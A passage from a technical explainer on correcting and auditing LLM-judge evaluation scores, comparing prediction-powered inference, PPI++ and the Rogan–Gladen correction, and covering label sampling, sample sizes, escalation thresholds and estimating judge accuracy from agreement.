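This is plain PPI when λ = 1 and uses only the human labels when λ = 0. Suppose the judge passes 69% of the labelled answers but only 66% of the rest. The labelled sample then probably contains more good answers than usual, so the human average should come down. The size of the adjustment depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict correctness. In the running example, 82% of the answers the judge passes are correct (5,400 of 6,600), compared with 18% of those it rejects (600 of 3,400). Each extra point in the judge's pass rate therefore suggests about 0.64 points of extra accuracy. The best λ is slightly lower, at 0.63, because the judge's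 average on the 9,800 unlabelled answers also has some random error.

According to *PPI++* (2023), the tuned method is "essentially never worse" than plain PPI or human labels alone, but that result is for large samples. Evaluators have to estimate λ from the labels, and the estimate may be poor with only a few dozen labels.

### Why a correction can be noisier than ignoring the judge

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the variance of each method. The table applies them to the running example, in which humans labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and only the judge graded the other 9,800. It shows standard errors (the typical size of the random error) in percentage points. The last column is for the same judge grading a system that answers 90% of questions correctly.

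| Method | 60% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Plain PPI | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| PPI++ | 2.7 | 1.9 |

All four are better than the raw score, which is 6 points off in both cases even though its standard error is only 0.5 points. For the system with 60% correct answers, an estimate from 67 human labels alone would have a typical error of at most 6 points.

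The Rogan–Gladen correction is nevertheless noisier than the 200 human labels on their own, and about as precise as 121 human labels without a judge. One reason is that it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the most direct evidence, that people found 120 of the 200 answers correct. It also divides by J, which increases every error in those rates by two thirds. Even an unlimited number of extra verdicts from the judge would lower the standard error only from 4.5 to 4.4.

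The next table shows how chance in the labelled sample affects each method. The judge passes 66% of the unlabelled answers throughout, and λ stays at 0.63.

| Labelled sample | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly typical | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Judge passes 28 of the 80 incorrect answers instead of 24 | 60.0% | 56.4% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
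| 130 correct answers instead of 120, usual error rates | 65.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 63.1% |

The judge could easily make four extra mistakes in the sample by chance, and that would move the Rogan–Gladen estimate by 3.6 points. The estimate does not change if the sample happens to contain an unusual number of correct answers.

Plain PPI can also be worse than ignoring the judge. Its noise comes mainly from how much the judge's error varies between answers, where a wrong acceptance counts as +1, a wrong rejection as −1 and a right verdict as 0. In the running example, 12% of the answers are wrong acceptances and 6% are wrong rejections, so the errors have a variance of 0.176. The human labels have a variance of 0.24, so the same sample estimates the average error more precisely than the average label. For the system with 90% correct answers, the errors have a variance of 0.116 and the labels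 only 0.09, so subtracting the average error adds more noise than it removes. PPI++ avoids this by lowering λ to 0.39.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and has graded a very large number of answers, both rates must be at least 85% for the correction to do so on a system that is right half the time. By the same formula, they must be at least 93% for a system that is right 90% of the time.

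Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, plain PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. With pass-or-fail verdicts and the best λ, PPI++ reaches the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve from the same data. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

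They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. With human labels for 10% of the votes (41 to 49 labels), the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which gives almost no information. However, applying the usual formula to the human labels alone gives intervals only 23 to 26 points wide, so even the best correction seems to have gained nothing with judges this weak and so few labels.

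### When the labels come from other answers

Chen and colleagues' proofs assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues object that this is often untrue. A team may collect labels once and reuse them for later systems that have a different share of correct answers.

Suppose the 200 labels come from an older system with 80% correct answers, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. The judge passes 78% of the labelled answers, so it appears to be 2 points too strict, but on the new system, where the true accuracy is still 60%, it is 6 points too generous.

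| Method | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 80% |
| PPI++ | 73% |
| Plain PPI | 68% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% |

PPI++ does worse than plain PPI here because it relies more on the human average, which describes the wrong system. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a true accuracy of 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased.

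The two papers start from different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have higher variance. Fiedler showed that the formulas are closely related. PPI++ transfers from one system to another without bias only if λ = 1 ÷ J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example above, λ = 1 ÷ 0.6 gives 80 + (66 − 78) ÷ 0.6 = 60%. The large λ also makes the estimate noisy, a drawback shared by any method that reuses labels in this way.

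The choice therefore depends on which assumption is more believable. The assumption behind PPI fails when evaluators reuse old labels, label mainly difficult or disputed answers, or change the mix of topics after labelling. They can avoid these problems by labelling a random sample from the current run.

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one system to the next. Suppose the new system's wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The judge would then report 74%, and a correction based on the old rates would give 73%, 13 points above the true score of 60%. Evaluators cannot rule this out by sampling the old labels carefully. Such changes may be common, because a system that makes fewer mistakes has probably stopped making the obvious ones first. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates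 for groups such as short and long answers, but this helps only if the groups capture whatever changed.

PPI++ is the better choice when evaluators can label a random sample of the answers they want to score. The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful when they only have labels for other answers and have good evidence that the judge's error rates are stable.

Both methods also need labels that the team did not use to develop the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this independence among the method's core assumptions. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the 200 labels, the judge will be more accurate on those 200 answers than on the other 9,800, and the correction will be too small. The paper also advises comparing the corrected result with an analysis of the labelled data alone. A large difference is a reason to check how the team drew the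 sample.

### Comparing two systems

Teams are most tempted to reuse labels when they have already labelled their current system's outputs and want to know whether a new system is better. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the current system, Gemma 3 12B as the challenger and Mistral Large as the judge. One third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

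| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for both, twice as many in total | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for both, same total as Qwen only | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

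With labels for Qwen only, the correction increased the error in both subjects. When the correction uses the same error rates for two systems, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. This restores the true gap if the judge's error rates are in fact the same for both systems, as in the running example, where a raw gap of 6 points becomes 10. If they differ, the correction enlarges a false gap and can never reverse its direction.

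PPI++ with labels for both systems did best, but its interval for biology still did not contain the true difference. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the method with the most convenient result.

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the judge's J for the two systems, with an interval. An interval that excludes zero, as in biology, is a clear warning against sharing labels. Sharing can still fail when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, yet the shared correction produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. The check also requires labels for every system, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

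### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any unbiased correction can gain from a judge when evaluators choose the labelled answers at random. They proved that the answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

largest possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

A gain of 2 means that 100 labels combined with the judge are as informative as 200 labels alone. The limit holds even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

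| Correlation with people | Largest possible gain | Value of 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.10 | 220 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 267 |
| 0.62 (running example) | 1.63 | 325 |
| 0.71 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 1,053 |

In the running example, PPI++ with 9,800 judged answers already makes the 200 human labels about as informative as 321, so judging millions more answers would add almost nothing.

High agreement with people does not guarantee a high correlation. If people pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes a random 90% agrees with them as often as the judge in the running example does. But its correlation with them is zero, so using it does not reduce the number of human labels needed.

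Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge no better than the system it grades saves at most half of the labels. If the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the system's accuracy, ρ² cannot exceed one half. For example, when 90% of a system's answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. A real judge with 90% agreement makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers. If it rejects all of the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones, only half of its rejections are correct, and the largest possible gain is a factor of 1.8.

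This limit applies to the judge in the running example when it grades the system with 90% correct answers, because the judge agrees with people on 88% of them. The largest possible gain is then a factor of about 1.3, so 200 labels can be as informative as at most 264.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real judges and systems, mostly leading models of 2024, on the exam benchmark MMLU and on human preferences in MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded 2 only when a strong model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the gain, but it stayed below 2 for systems about as good as the judge. They note that earlier studies of PPI for language models rarely reported gains above 1.5.

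The limit of 2 does not apply to every task, because it depends on how the judge's accuracy at grading compares with the system's accuracy at answering, and grading is sometimes much easier. For example, a judge with a reference answer may grade well on questions that it could not answer itself. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is below 1, the limit rises to 2 ÷ ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore save up to three quarters of the labels. Choosing carefully which answers to label can also help, but that is a separate problem from correcting the score.

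The gain is smallest when a new system is better than any available judge, which is when evaluators most want it. The raw score can also be badly misleading then. Dorner and colleagues took a Claude model's answers to MMLU questions, replaced some of the wrong answers with right ones to create better imaginary models, and scored them all against GPT-4's answers. The imaginary models fell in the ranking as they improved. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, the judge marked some right answers as errors because it had answered those questions wrong itself. A correction removes this bias, but evaluators still need at least half as many labels as they would without a judge.

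### Passing or failing a system

Sometimes evaluators only need to know whether a system meets a standard, for example that fewer than 15% of its answers are wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Rogan–Gladen idea to this question. Its method assumes that the system fails unless strong evidence shows that it passes, and aims to pass an unacceptable system at most 5% of the time.

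Comparing the raw score with the standard can pass a system that should fail or fail one that should pass. The judge in the running example rejects 34% of the answers, so the system would meet a limit of 35% wrong answers, although 40% are wrong. It rejects 16% of the answers from the system with 90% correct answers, so that system would fail a limit of 15%, although only 10% are wrong.

Feng and colleagues first convert the limit into the share of answers that the judge would reject if the system were exactly at the limit:

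converted limit = (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − limit) + specificity × limit

A limit of 15% converts to a judge rejection rate of 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 19%. The method then lowers this converted limit to allow for random error in the judge's rejection rate, sensitivity and specificity. With 200 labels, 180 for correct answers and 20 for incorrect ones, the final cut-off is 14.9%. The judge rejects 16%, so the system fails even though it meets the standard.

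If the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 18.3% and the system would pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference in performance the "Oracle Gap". Human labels alone also outperform their test in this example. With only the same 200 labels, the system would pass if fewer than 10.9% of the labelled answers were wrong, and 10% are. It would also pass under PPI++, which puts the upper limit for the share of wrong answers at about 13%.

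Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which their test is more likely than human labels alone to pass a good system. The judge's J must be large compared with the noise in its error rates, and the requirement is stricter for systems that rarely fail. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, tests based on PPI usually had the better chance of passing a good system, especially when the judge was poor.

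Feng and colleagues accept this loss because their test makes the judge's error rates explicit, which helps evaluators decide whether to replace the judge. But evaluators who make the decision with PPI++ can still calculate and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the same labels. The 5% guarantee is also approximate, because the proof allows an additional error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that their method may be inaccurate when there are very few labels or failures are rare, both of which are common in safety testing.

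### Thirty labelled searches

A correction has also helped Amazon choose between versions of a product. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI++ to the company's search engines to estimate the share of a search's top results that are relevant. People and LLM judges label one result at a time, so the judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, and a program combines these probabilities into an expected score for the whole search. The correction then compares this score with the score from human labels.

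*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimates the relevance of the top four results on a public set of shopping searches. With 30 human-labelled searches alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 unlabelled searches reduced it to 3.50.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so this reduction is equivalent to having about 48 labelled searches instead of 30, or 1.6 times as many. Sonnet's judgments cost $946. With the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, they cost $79 and the standard error was 3.86, which is equivalent to about 40 labelled searches. Divekar also found that 3,000 unlabelled searches worked nearly as well as 60,000, which would reduce Sonnet's cost to about $47.

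Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how hard human labels are to get. In a separate test on a live search system, experts labelled 100 searches in two hours. At that pace, labelling the 18 extra searches would take about 22 minutes, so a team with experts available might label more instead. The correction is more useful when each label takes an hour or requires a specialist who is hard to find.

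The live test compared the existing search system with two new versions, using the 100 human labels and 8,400 judgments from a language model. The model's judgments alone could not separate the three versions, because the model overrated all of them by similar amounts. The corrected scores ranked one new version first, the other second and the existing system last. A trial with real customers confirmed this order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4% and the click rate by nearly 6%. This agreement is encouraging because the trial's outcome involved no judge, although a random guess would put three versions in the right order one time in six.

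## Which outputs should people check, and how many?

Evaluators should normally choose outputs for the spot-check at random, with every output equally likely to be picked. The sample then tends to contain the judge's mistakes in their true proportions, including kinds that nobody suspected. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the example of an invented student who tests an instruction to write plainly. The judge gives longer answers higher scores and plain writing shortens the answers, so the raw scores are biased against the new instruction. The student labels 15 random outputs from each version without knowing which version they came from. These labels are enough to correct the bias even if the student never finds its cause, although such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

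### What a small sample can miss

If reviewers check 100 random verdicts and find no mistakes, the judge's error rate could still be close to 3%, because a judge with that error rate would get all 100 right about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate when reviewers find no mistakes is three divided by the number of verdicts checked, so 300 checks without a mistake rule out rates much above 1%.

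Random checks can easily miss rare faults. Suppose the code misreads an unusual answer format that occurs in 0.5% of outputs. A random sample of 200 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one such output, and raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 600.

Some published audits are much smaller. Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, used GPT-5 to check whether 2,258 database queries matched the questions they were meant to answer. GPT-5 accepted 1,024 of them, which became a new test set. People then checked 30 of the verdicts and agreed with 21, or 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 52% to 83%, so GPT-5 could have been right only about half the time or more than 80% of the time.

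People disagreed with two of the judge's 15 acceptances and seven of its 15 rejections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the judge errs on the side of rejection, which leaves a test set of mostly valid items. But two mistakes in 15 acceptances are compatible with an error rate from 4% to 38%, or roughly 40 to 390 faulty items in the test set. If both kinds of verdict were equally unreliable, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. The researchers acknowledge that their audits are small.

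### Sampling by the judge's verdict

A random sample may contain too few examples of the rarer verdict. If a judge rejects 5% of outputs, 200 random checks will include only about 10 rejections. Evaluators can instead sample the passes and the rejections separately.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, did this for a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, on which DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether each answer matched a reference. They selected 225 answers that the judge had marked correct and 225 that it had marked incorrect. Reviewers who could not see the verdicts disagreed with 22 of the first group and 9 of the second. (The published table of results adds up to 229 and 221, which hardly affects the calculations below.)

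These counts show how far each verdict can be trusted. About 90% of the "correct" verdicts were right, as were 96% of the "incorrect" ones. The counts do not directly give the judge's sensitivity, because the share of truly correct answers it marked correct in the sample (203 of 212, or 96%) depends on the decision to sample both verdicts equally.

Suppose the same judge marks only 20% of 10,000 answers correct, and each kind of verdict is wrong as often as in the audit. Then 22 in every 225 of the 2,000 "correct" verdicts are wrong, and 9 in every 225 of the 8,000 "incorrect" verdicts are wrong.

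| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks correct | 1,804 | 196 | 2,000 |
| Judge marks incorrect | 320 | 7,680 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,124 | 7,876 | 10,000 |

About 21% of the answers are actually correct, and the judge's sensitivity is 1,804 ÷ 2,124, or 85%. The nine mistaken rejections matter most because each one represents about 36 answers in the full set. The 95% interval for the rate of mistaken rejections runs from about 2% to 7% of rejections, and that uncertainty alone would put the sensitivity between 75% and 91%. Labelling more rejected answers would narrow that range.

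The 20% is an assumption. The five models that Xu and colleagues tested scored between 32% and 48%. If the judge marked 40% of answers correct, its sensitivity would be about 94%. The audit also had equal numbers of answers from each subject area, so a full calculation would have to reweight by subject. Sports, for example, made up one sixth of the audited answers but only 3 of the benchmark's 68 tasks.

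Confusing a judge's precision with its sensitivity can reverse a conclusion. Precision is the share of a given verdict, such as "correct", that is right. Singh and colleagues audited 57 verdicts from another judge and found eight wrong rejections and one wrong acceptance. They report the judge's "precision" as 70% for correct answers and 97% for incorrect ones. A precision of 70% would mean that 8 of 27 accepted answers were wrong, but the audit found only one wrong acceptance. The figures fit the counts only if they are sensitivity (the judge accepted 19 of 27 correct answers) and specificity (it rejected 29 of 30 incorrect ones).

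Sampling by verdict can also make the estimated accuracy more precise. In the running example, an estimate from 200 random human labels has a standard error of 3.5 points. If evaluators sample the two verdicts in their natural proportions (132 passes and 68 rejections) and weight the results accordingly, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, the same as with PPI++. With 100 of each verdict, it is 2.9 points.

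### Splitting labels between correct and incorrect answers

To make the Rogan–Gladen correction more precise, Lee and colleagues propose choosing how many truly correct and truly incorrect answers to label:

1. Run the judge on all the outputs and record its reported score, p.
2. Label a small pilot sample, for example 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers.
3. Divide the judge's error rate on incorrect answers by its error rate on correct ones, and call the result κ.
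4. Split the labels so that the number of incorrect answers is (1 ÷ p − 1) × √κ times the number of correct ones.

In the running example, p is 0.66 and κ is 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, so the multiplier is 0.89. With 200 labels, people would check about 94 incorrect and 106 correct answers.

Lee and colleagues found that the adaptive split gives shorter intervals than an equal split, but its advantage over a random sample is less clear. For the system with 90% correct answers, the corrected score has a standard error of 4.6 points with an equal split, 3.9 with the adaptive split, and 3.8 with a random sample of about 180 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones. The adaptive formula is an approximation that assumes an accurate judge, and this judge's specificity of 0.7 is too low for the formula to find the best split.

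A larger problem is that nobody knows which answers are incorrect until people label them. The adaptive split for the 90% system needs about 50 incorrect answers, and reviewers would have to label about 500 random answers to find them. They could search only the judge's rejections instead, but they would miss the incorrect answers it passed and so overestimate the judge's specificity.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested whether this correction reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models judged one another's answers to exam questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and tested model on each of two benchmarks. Even with the best possible split, and without counting the work of finding incorrect answers, the correction needed fewer labels than plain random labelling for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro. It never did on MMMU-Pro, whose questions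 include images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its scores would have taken four times as many labels as plain random labelling.

### How many labels a target requires

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the number of labels as a question of study design. In the first stage, the judge rates all N outputs. In the second, people rate a random subset. Evaluators first work out n*, the number of human labels they would need without a judge. They also need R², the square of the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. Rearranged, Kim's formula for the number of human labels is:

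n = n* × (1 − R²) ÷ (1 − R² × n* ÷ N)

Suppose a study would need n* = 200 human labels without a judge, and R² is 0.7. People need to label only 65 outputs if the judge rates 2,000, and 93 if it rates 400. However many outputs the judge rates, people must label at least n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. Dorner and colleagues found the same limit.

The next table applies the formula to the running example, where R² is 0.385 and the judge grades all 10,000 answers.

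| 95% margin of error | Human labels alone | Human labels with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points each way | 92 | 57 |
| 5 points each way | 369 | 230 |
| 3 points each way | 1,024 | 656 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels, with or without the judge. Evaluators should therefore decide how large a difference matters before labelling. A sample of 57 is enough to show that a system is far below a standard, but too small to distinguish two systems that differ by three points.

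The formula depends on knowing R² in advance. If evaluators plan for 0.7 and label 65 outputs, but the true value is 0.5, their estimate will be as precise as one from 126 human labels instead of 200. A small pilot can easily be this far off. If ratings follow a bell curve, an R² of 0.7 in a pilot of 30 outputs is compatible with true values from about 0.47 to 0.85. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying several.

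When the judge is more reliable on some topics than others, evaluators can label more of the outputs on which it is weak. One of Kim's examples has two types of output, with 500 outputs of each and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3. The most efficient split is 33 labels for the first type and 61 for the second, or 94 in total. By the same formula, labelling both types at the same rate would take about 101. A poor split can take far more, since 195 labels, with 150 for the first type and 45 for the second, give no more precision than the best 94. In the cases Kim examined, the best split needed at most 12.9% fewer labels than a single rate, and barely 2% fewer when the R² values were 0.6 and 0.3.

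### Checking uncertain outputs more often

Evaluators can also give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) introduced a method that collects more labels where a model is uncertain and relies on the model's predictions where it is confident. The method divides each labelled result by the output's known probability of selection to keep the estimate unbiased, so an output with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 outputs.

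Suppose the judge in the running example has low confidence on 2,000 answers and high confidence on the other 8,000. It misgrades 840 of the low-confidence answers (42%) and 960 of the high-confidence answers (12%), which add up to the example's 1,800 mistakes. If reviewers label 100 answers from each group, they will find about 42 and 12 mistakes. Pooling the two samples without weights gives an error rate of 27%, which is too high because low-confidence answers are half of the sample but only a fifth of the full set. Each labelled answer should count as 20 answers in the low-confidence group and 80 in the high-confidence group. The estimate is then 42 × 20 + 12 × 80 = 1,800 mistakes, or 18%.

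| Labels for unsure and confident answers | Mistakes found | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 160 (natural proportions) | 36 | 2.6 points |
| 55 and 145 (most precise) | 41 | 2.5 points |
| 100 and 100 | 54 | 2.8 points |
| 200 and 0 | 84 | Cannot be estimated |

Concentrating checks on uncertain outputs finds more mistakes to correct, but in this example it barely improves the estimate of the error rate, and concentrating them further soon makes the estimate worse. The gain is much larger when confidence predicts well which verdicts are correct. If only 1% of the confident verdicts were wrong, the most precise split of checks between confident and uncertain outputs would have a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 for a simple random sample.

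Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits with 200 labels. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every group received the same number of labels, 2.46 when each received labels in proportion to its size, and 2.41 with the best possible split. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than ignoring confidence. Most of the answers were in one group, and the equal split used too many labels on the small groups. The confidence figures don't have to be accurate, because they only sort the answers into groups, but the method gains little if they sort badly.

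Very low selection probabilities are risky. If each confident answer in the running example had only a 0.1% chance of selection, each mistake found there would count as 1,000 mistakes and raise the estimated error rate by 10 points. The check would also have a 38% chance of finding none of the 960 mistakes. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy, and proposes a more cautious version of the method. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning from the data how strongly selection should depend on uncertainty. They tested their approach on medical images, social science data and proteomics, so its value for checking language-model judges is less certain.

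### Escalating doubtful verdicts

In many pipelines, people review outputs to replace doubtful verdicts rather than to estimate an error rate. The judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; ICLR 2025) shows how to do this with a statistical guarantee.

Jung and colleagues' method begins with a set of comparisons that people have already labelled, usually 500. It tries a very strict threshold for the judge's confidence first and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates a cautious upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people on comparisons above the threshold, and it stops before that limit exceeds the permitted rate. Suppose the permitted rate is 15% and 300 of the 500 comparisons are above the threshold. The judge may then disagree with people on at most 36 of them (12%), because the sample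 may understate the true disagreement rate. With their settings, the chosen threshold keeps disagreement within the permitted rate at least 90% of the time.

Confidence figures taken directly from the models were too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompted each judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results, so confidence is low when the answers differ. The system starts each comparison with a cheap model, Mistral 7B, and moves to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 Turbo if confidence is too low. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

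The table shows results from 1,000 random divisions of the data. The last row uses a cheaper version with one prompt per judge.

| Task | Target agreement with people | Comparisons given a verdict | Trials that met the target | Trials in which GPT-4 Turbo alone met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 0% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 13.9% |

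These judges are now old, and stronger ones would probably give verdicts on more comparisons. The guarantee applies to any judge model, but it assumes that the 500 labelled comparisons are a random sample of the kind the judge will face. The target was still met in over 90% of trials when the labelled comparisons and those being judged came from different chatbots.

The comparisons without a verdict were also harder for people, whose average agreement was 81.5%, compared with 90.2% on the rest. Teams that send such cases to a single reviewer should therefore expect less reliable labels than in an ordinary spot-check. At a coverage of 63.2%, people would have to label 3,680 of 10,000 outputs, which would take about 300 hours at five minutes each. The 6,320 verdicts that no reviewer sees could include up to 948 mistakes and still meet the 85% target.

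### Mistakes that nobody flags

Some teams have people review only the items on which judges disagree, which misses every mistake that all the judges share. In Kohli's study of nine judges, 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Reviewing all 681 disputed items could have corrected about 251 wrong majority verdicts, but it would have given no evidence that the other 29 mistakes existed, because the results of that review don't depend on how many unanimous verdicts are wrong.

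A small random check of the unanimous items would have exposed the problem. A sample of 30 would have contained about three wrong verdicts on average, with roughly a 95% chance of at least one. Evaluators who escalate doubtful cases should therefore reserve some of their human labels for a random sample of all outputs, including those on which every judge is confident. With 100 such labels, an estimated error rate of 18% has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points.

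A better judge reduces the number of random human checks needed, but no realistic judge can replace them all. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied platforms that rank models from human votes and choose which pair to show next. By using a judge to reduce random comparisons, they cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations without losing precision. They also proved that if the chance of showing people a particular pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate as votes accumulate. The only exception they identify is a judge that predicts every human vote perfectly, which is impossible when people's preferences vary.

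## Can agreement on unlabelled items show how accurate the judges are?

Verdicts from language models cost far less than human labels, so evaluators would like to estimate their judges' accuracy from the verdicts alone. Two judges are not enough, because they can agree often by sharing mistakes as well as by being accurate. With three or more judges, evaluators can estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, but only if they assume conditional independence, which means that, given the true label, one judge's verdict carries no information about another's.

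### Guessing the labels, then the error rates

The idea comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. If evaluators knew the true labels, they could count each judge's mistakes. If they knew each judge's error rates, they could work out the most probable labels. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts with neither and alternates between the two:

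1. Guess the labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each judge's verdicts with the guessed labels to estimate its sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and three independent judges grade 90%, 80% and 70% of all answers correctly, with each judge's sensitivity equal to its specificity. The judges agree with the majority vote on 89%, 85% and 77% of answers, and these figures are the first estimates of their accuracy. The second round gives 88%, 82% and 72%. The estimates reach the true values after many more rounds, and Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm in their abstract as "slow but sure".

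Expectation-maximization (EM) is less reliable when its first guess is poor. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, point out that EM often stops at a solution that small changes can't improve, even though a much better one exists.

### Solving for accuracy directly

Parisi and colleagues found a method that needs no first guess. It records a pass as +1 and a fail as −1, and calculates the covariance of each pair of judges, which measures how strongly their verdicts vary together. If the judges are conditionally independent, then:

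covariance of judges 1 and 2 = J₁ × J₂ × (1 − b²)

J is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), and b is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. In the example, b is 0 and the three judges have J values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Because each judge passes half of the answers, the covariance between two judges is the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree.

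| Judges | Agree | Disagree | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% accurate | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| 90% and 70% accurate | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| 80% and 70% accurate | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

Evaluators who see only the verdicts can calculate all three covariances, which gives them three equations for three unknown J values. For the first judge, they multiply the two covariances that involve it and divide by the third:

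J₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

So J₁ is 0.8, and the judge's accuracy is (1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 90%. The same steps give exactly 80% and 70% for the other two judges. A larger panel has more pairs than judges, so a program looks for the J values that best fit all the covariances. Statisticians call the method spectral because it does this with an eigenvector calculation.

The covariances would be the same if the judges were right on only 10%, 20% and 30% of answers, because reversing every judge's verdicts leaves their agreement unchanged. The method therefore has to assume that most of the judges do better than chance.

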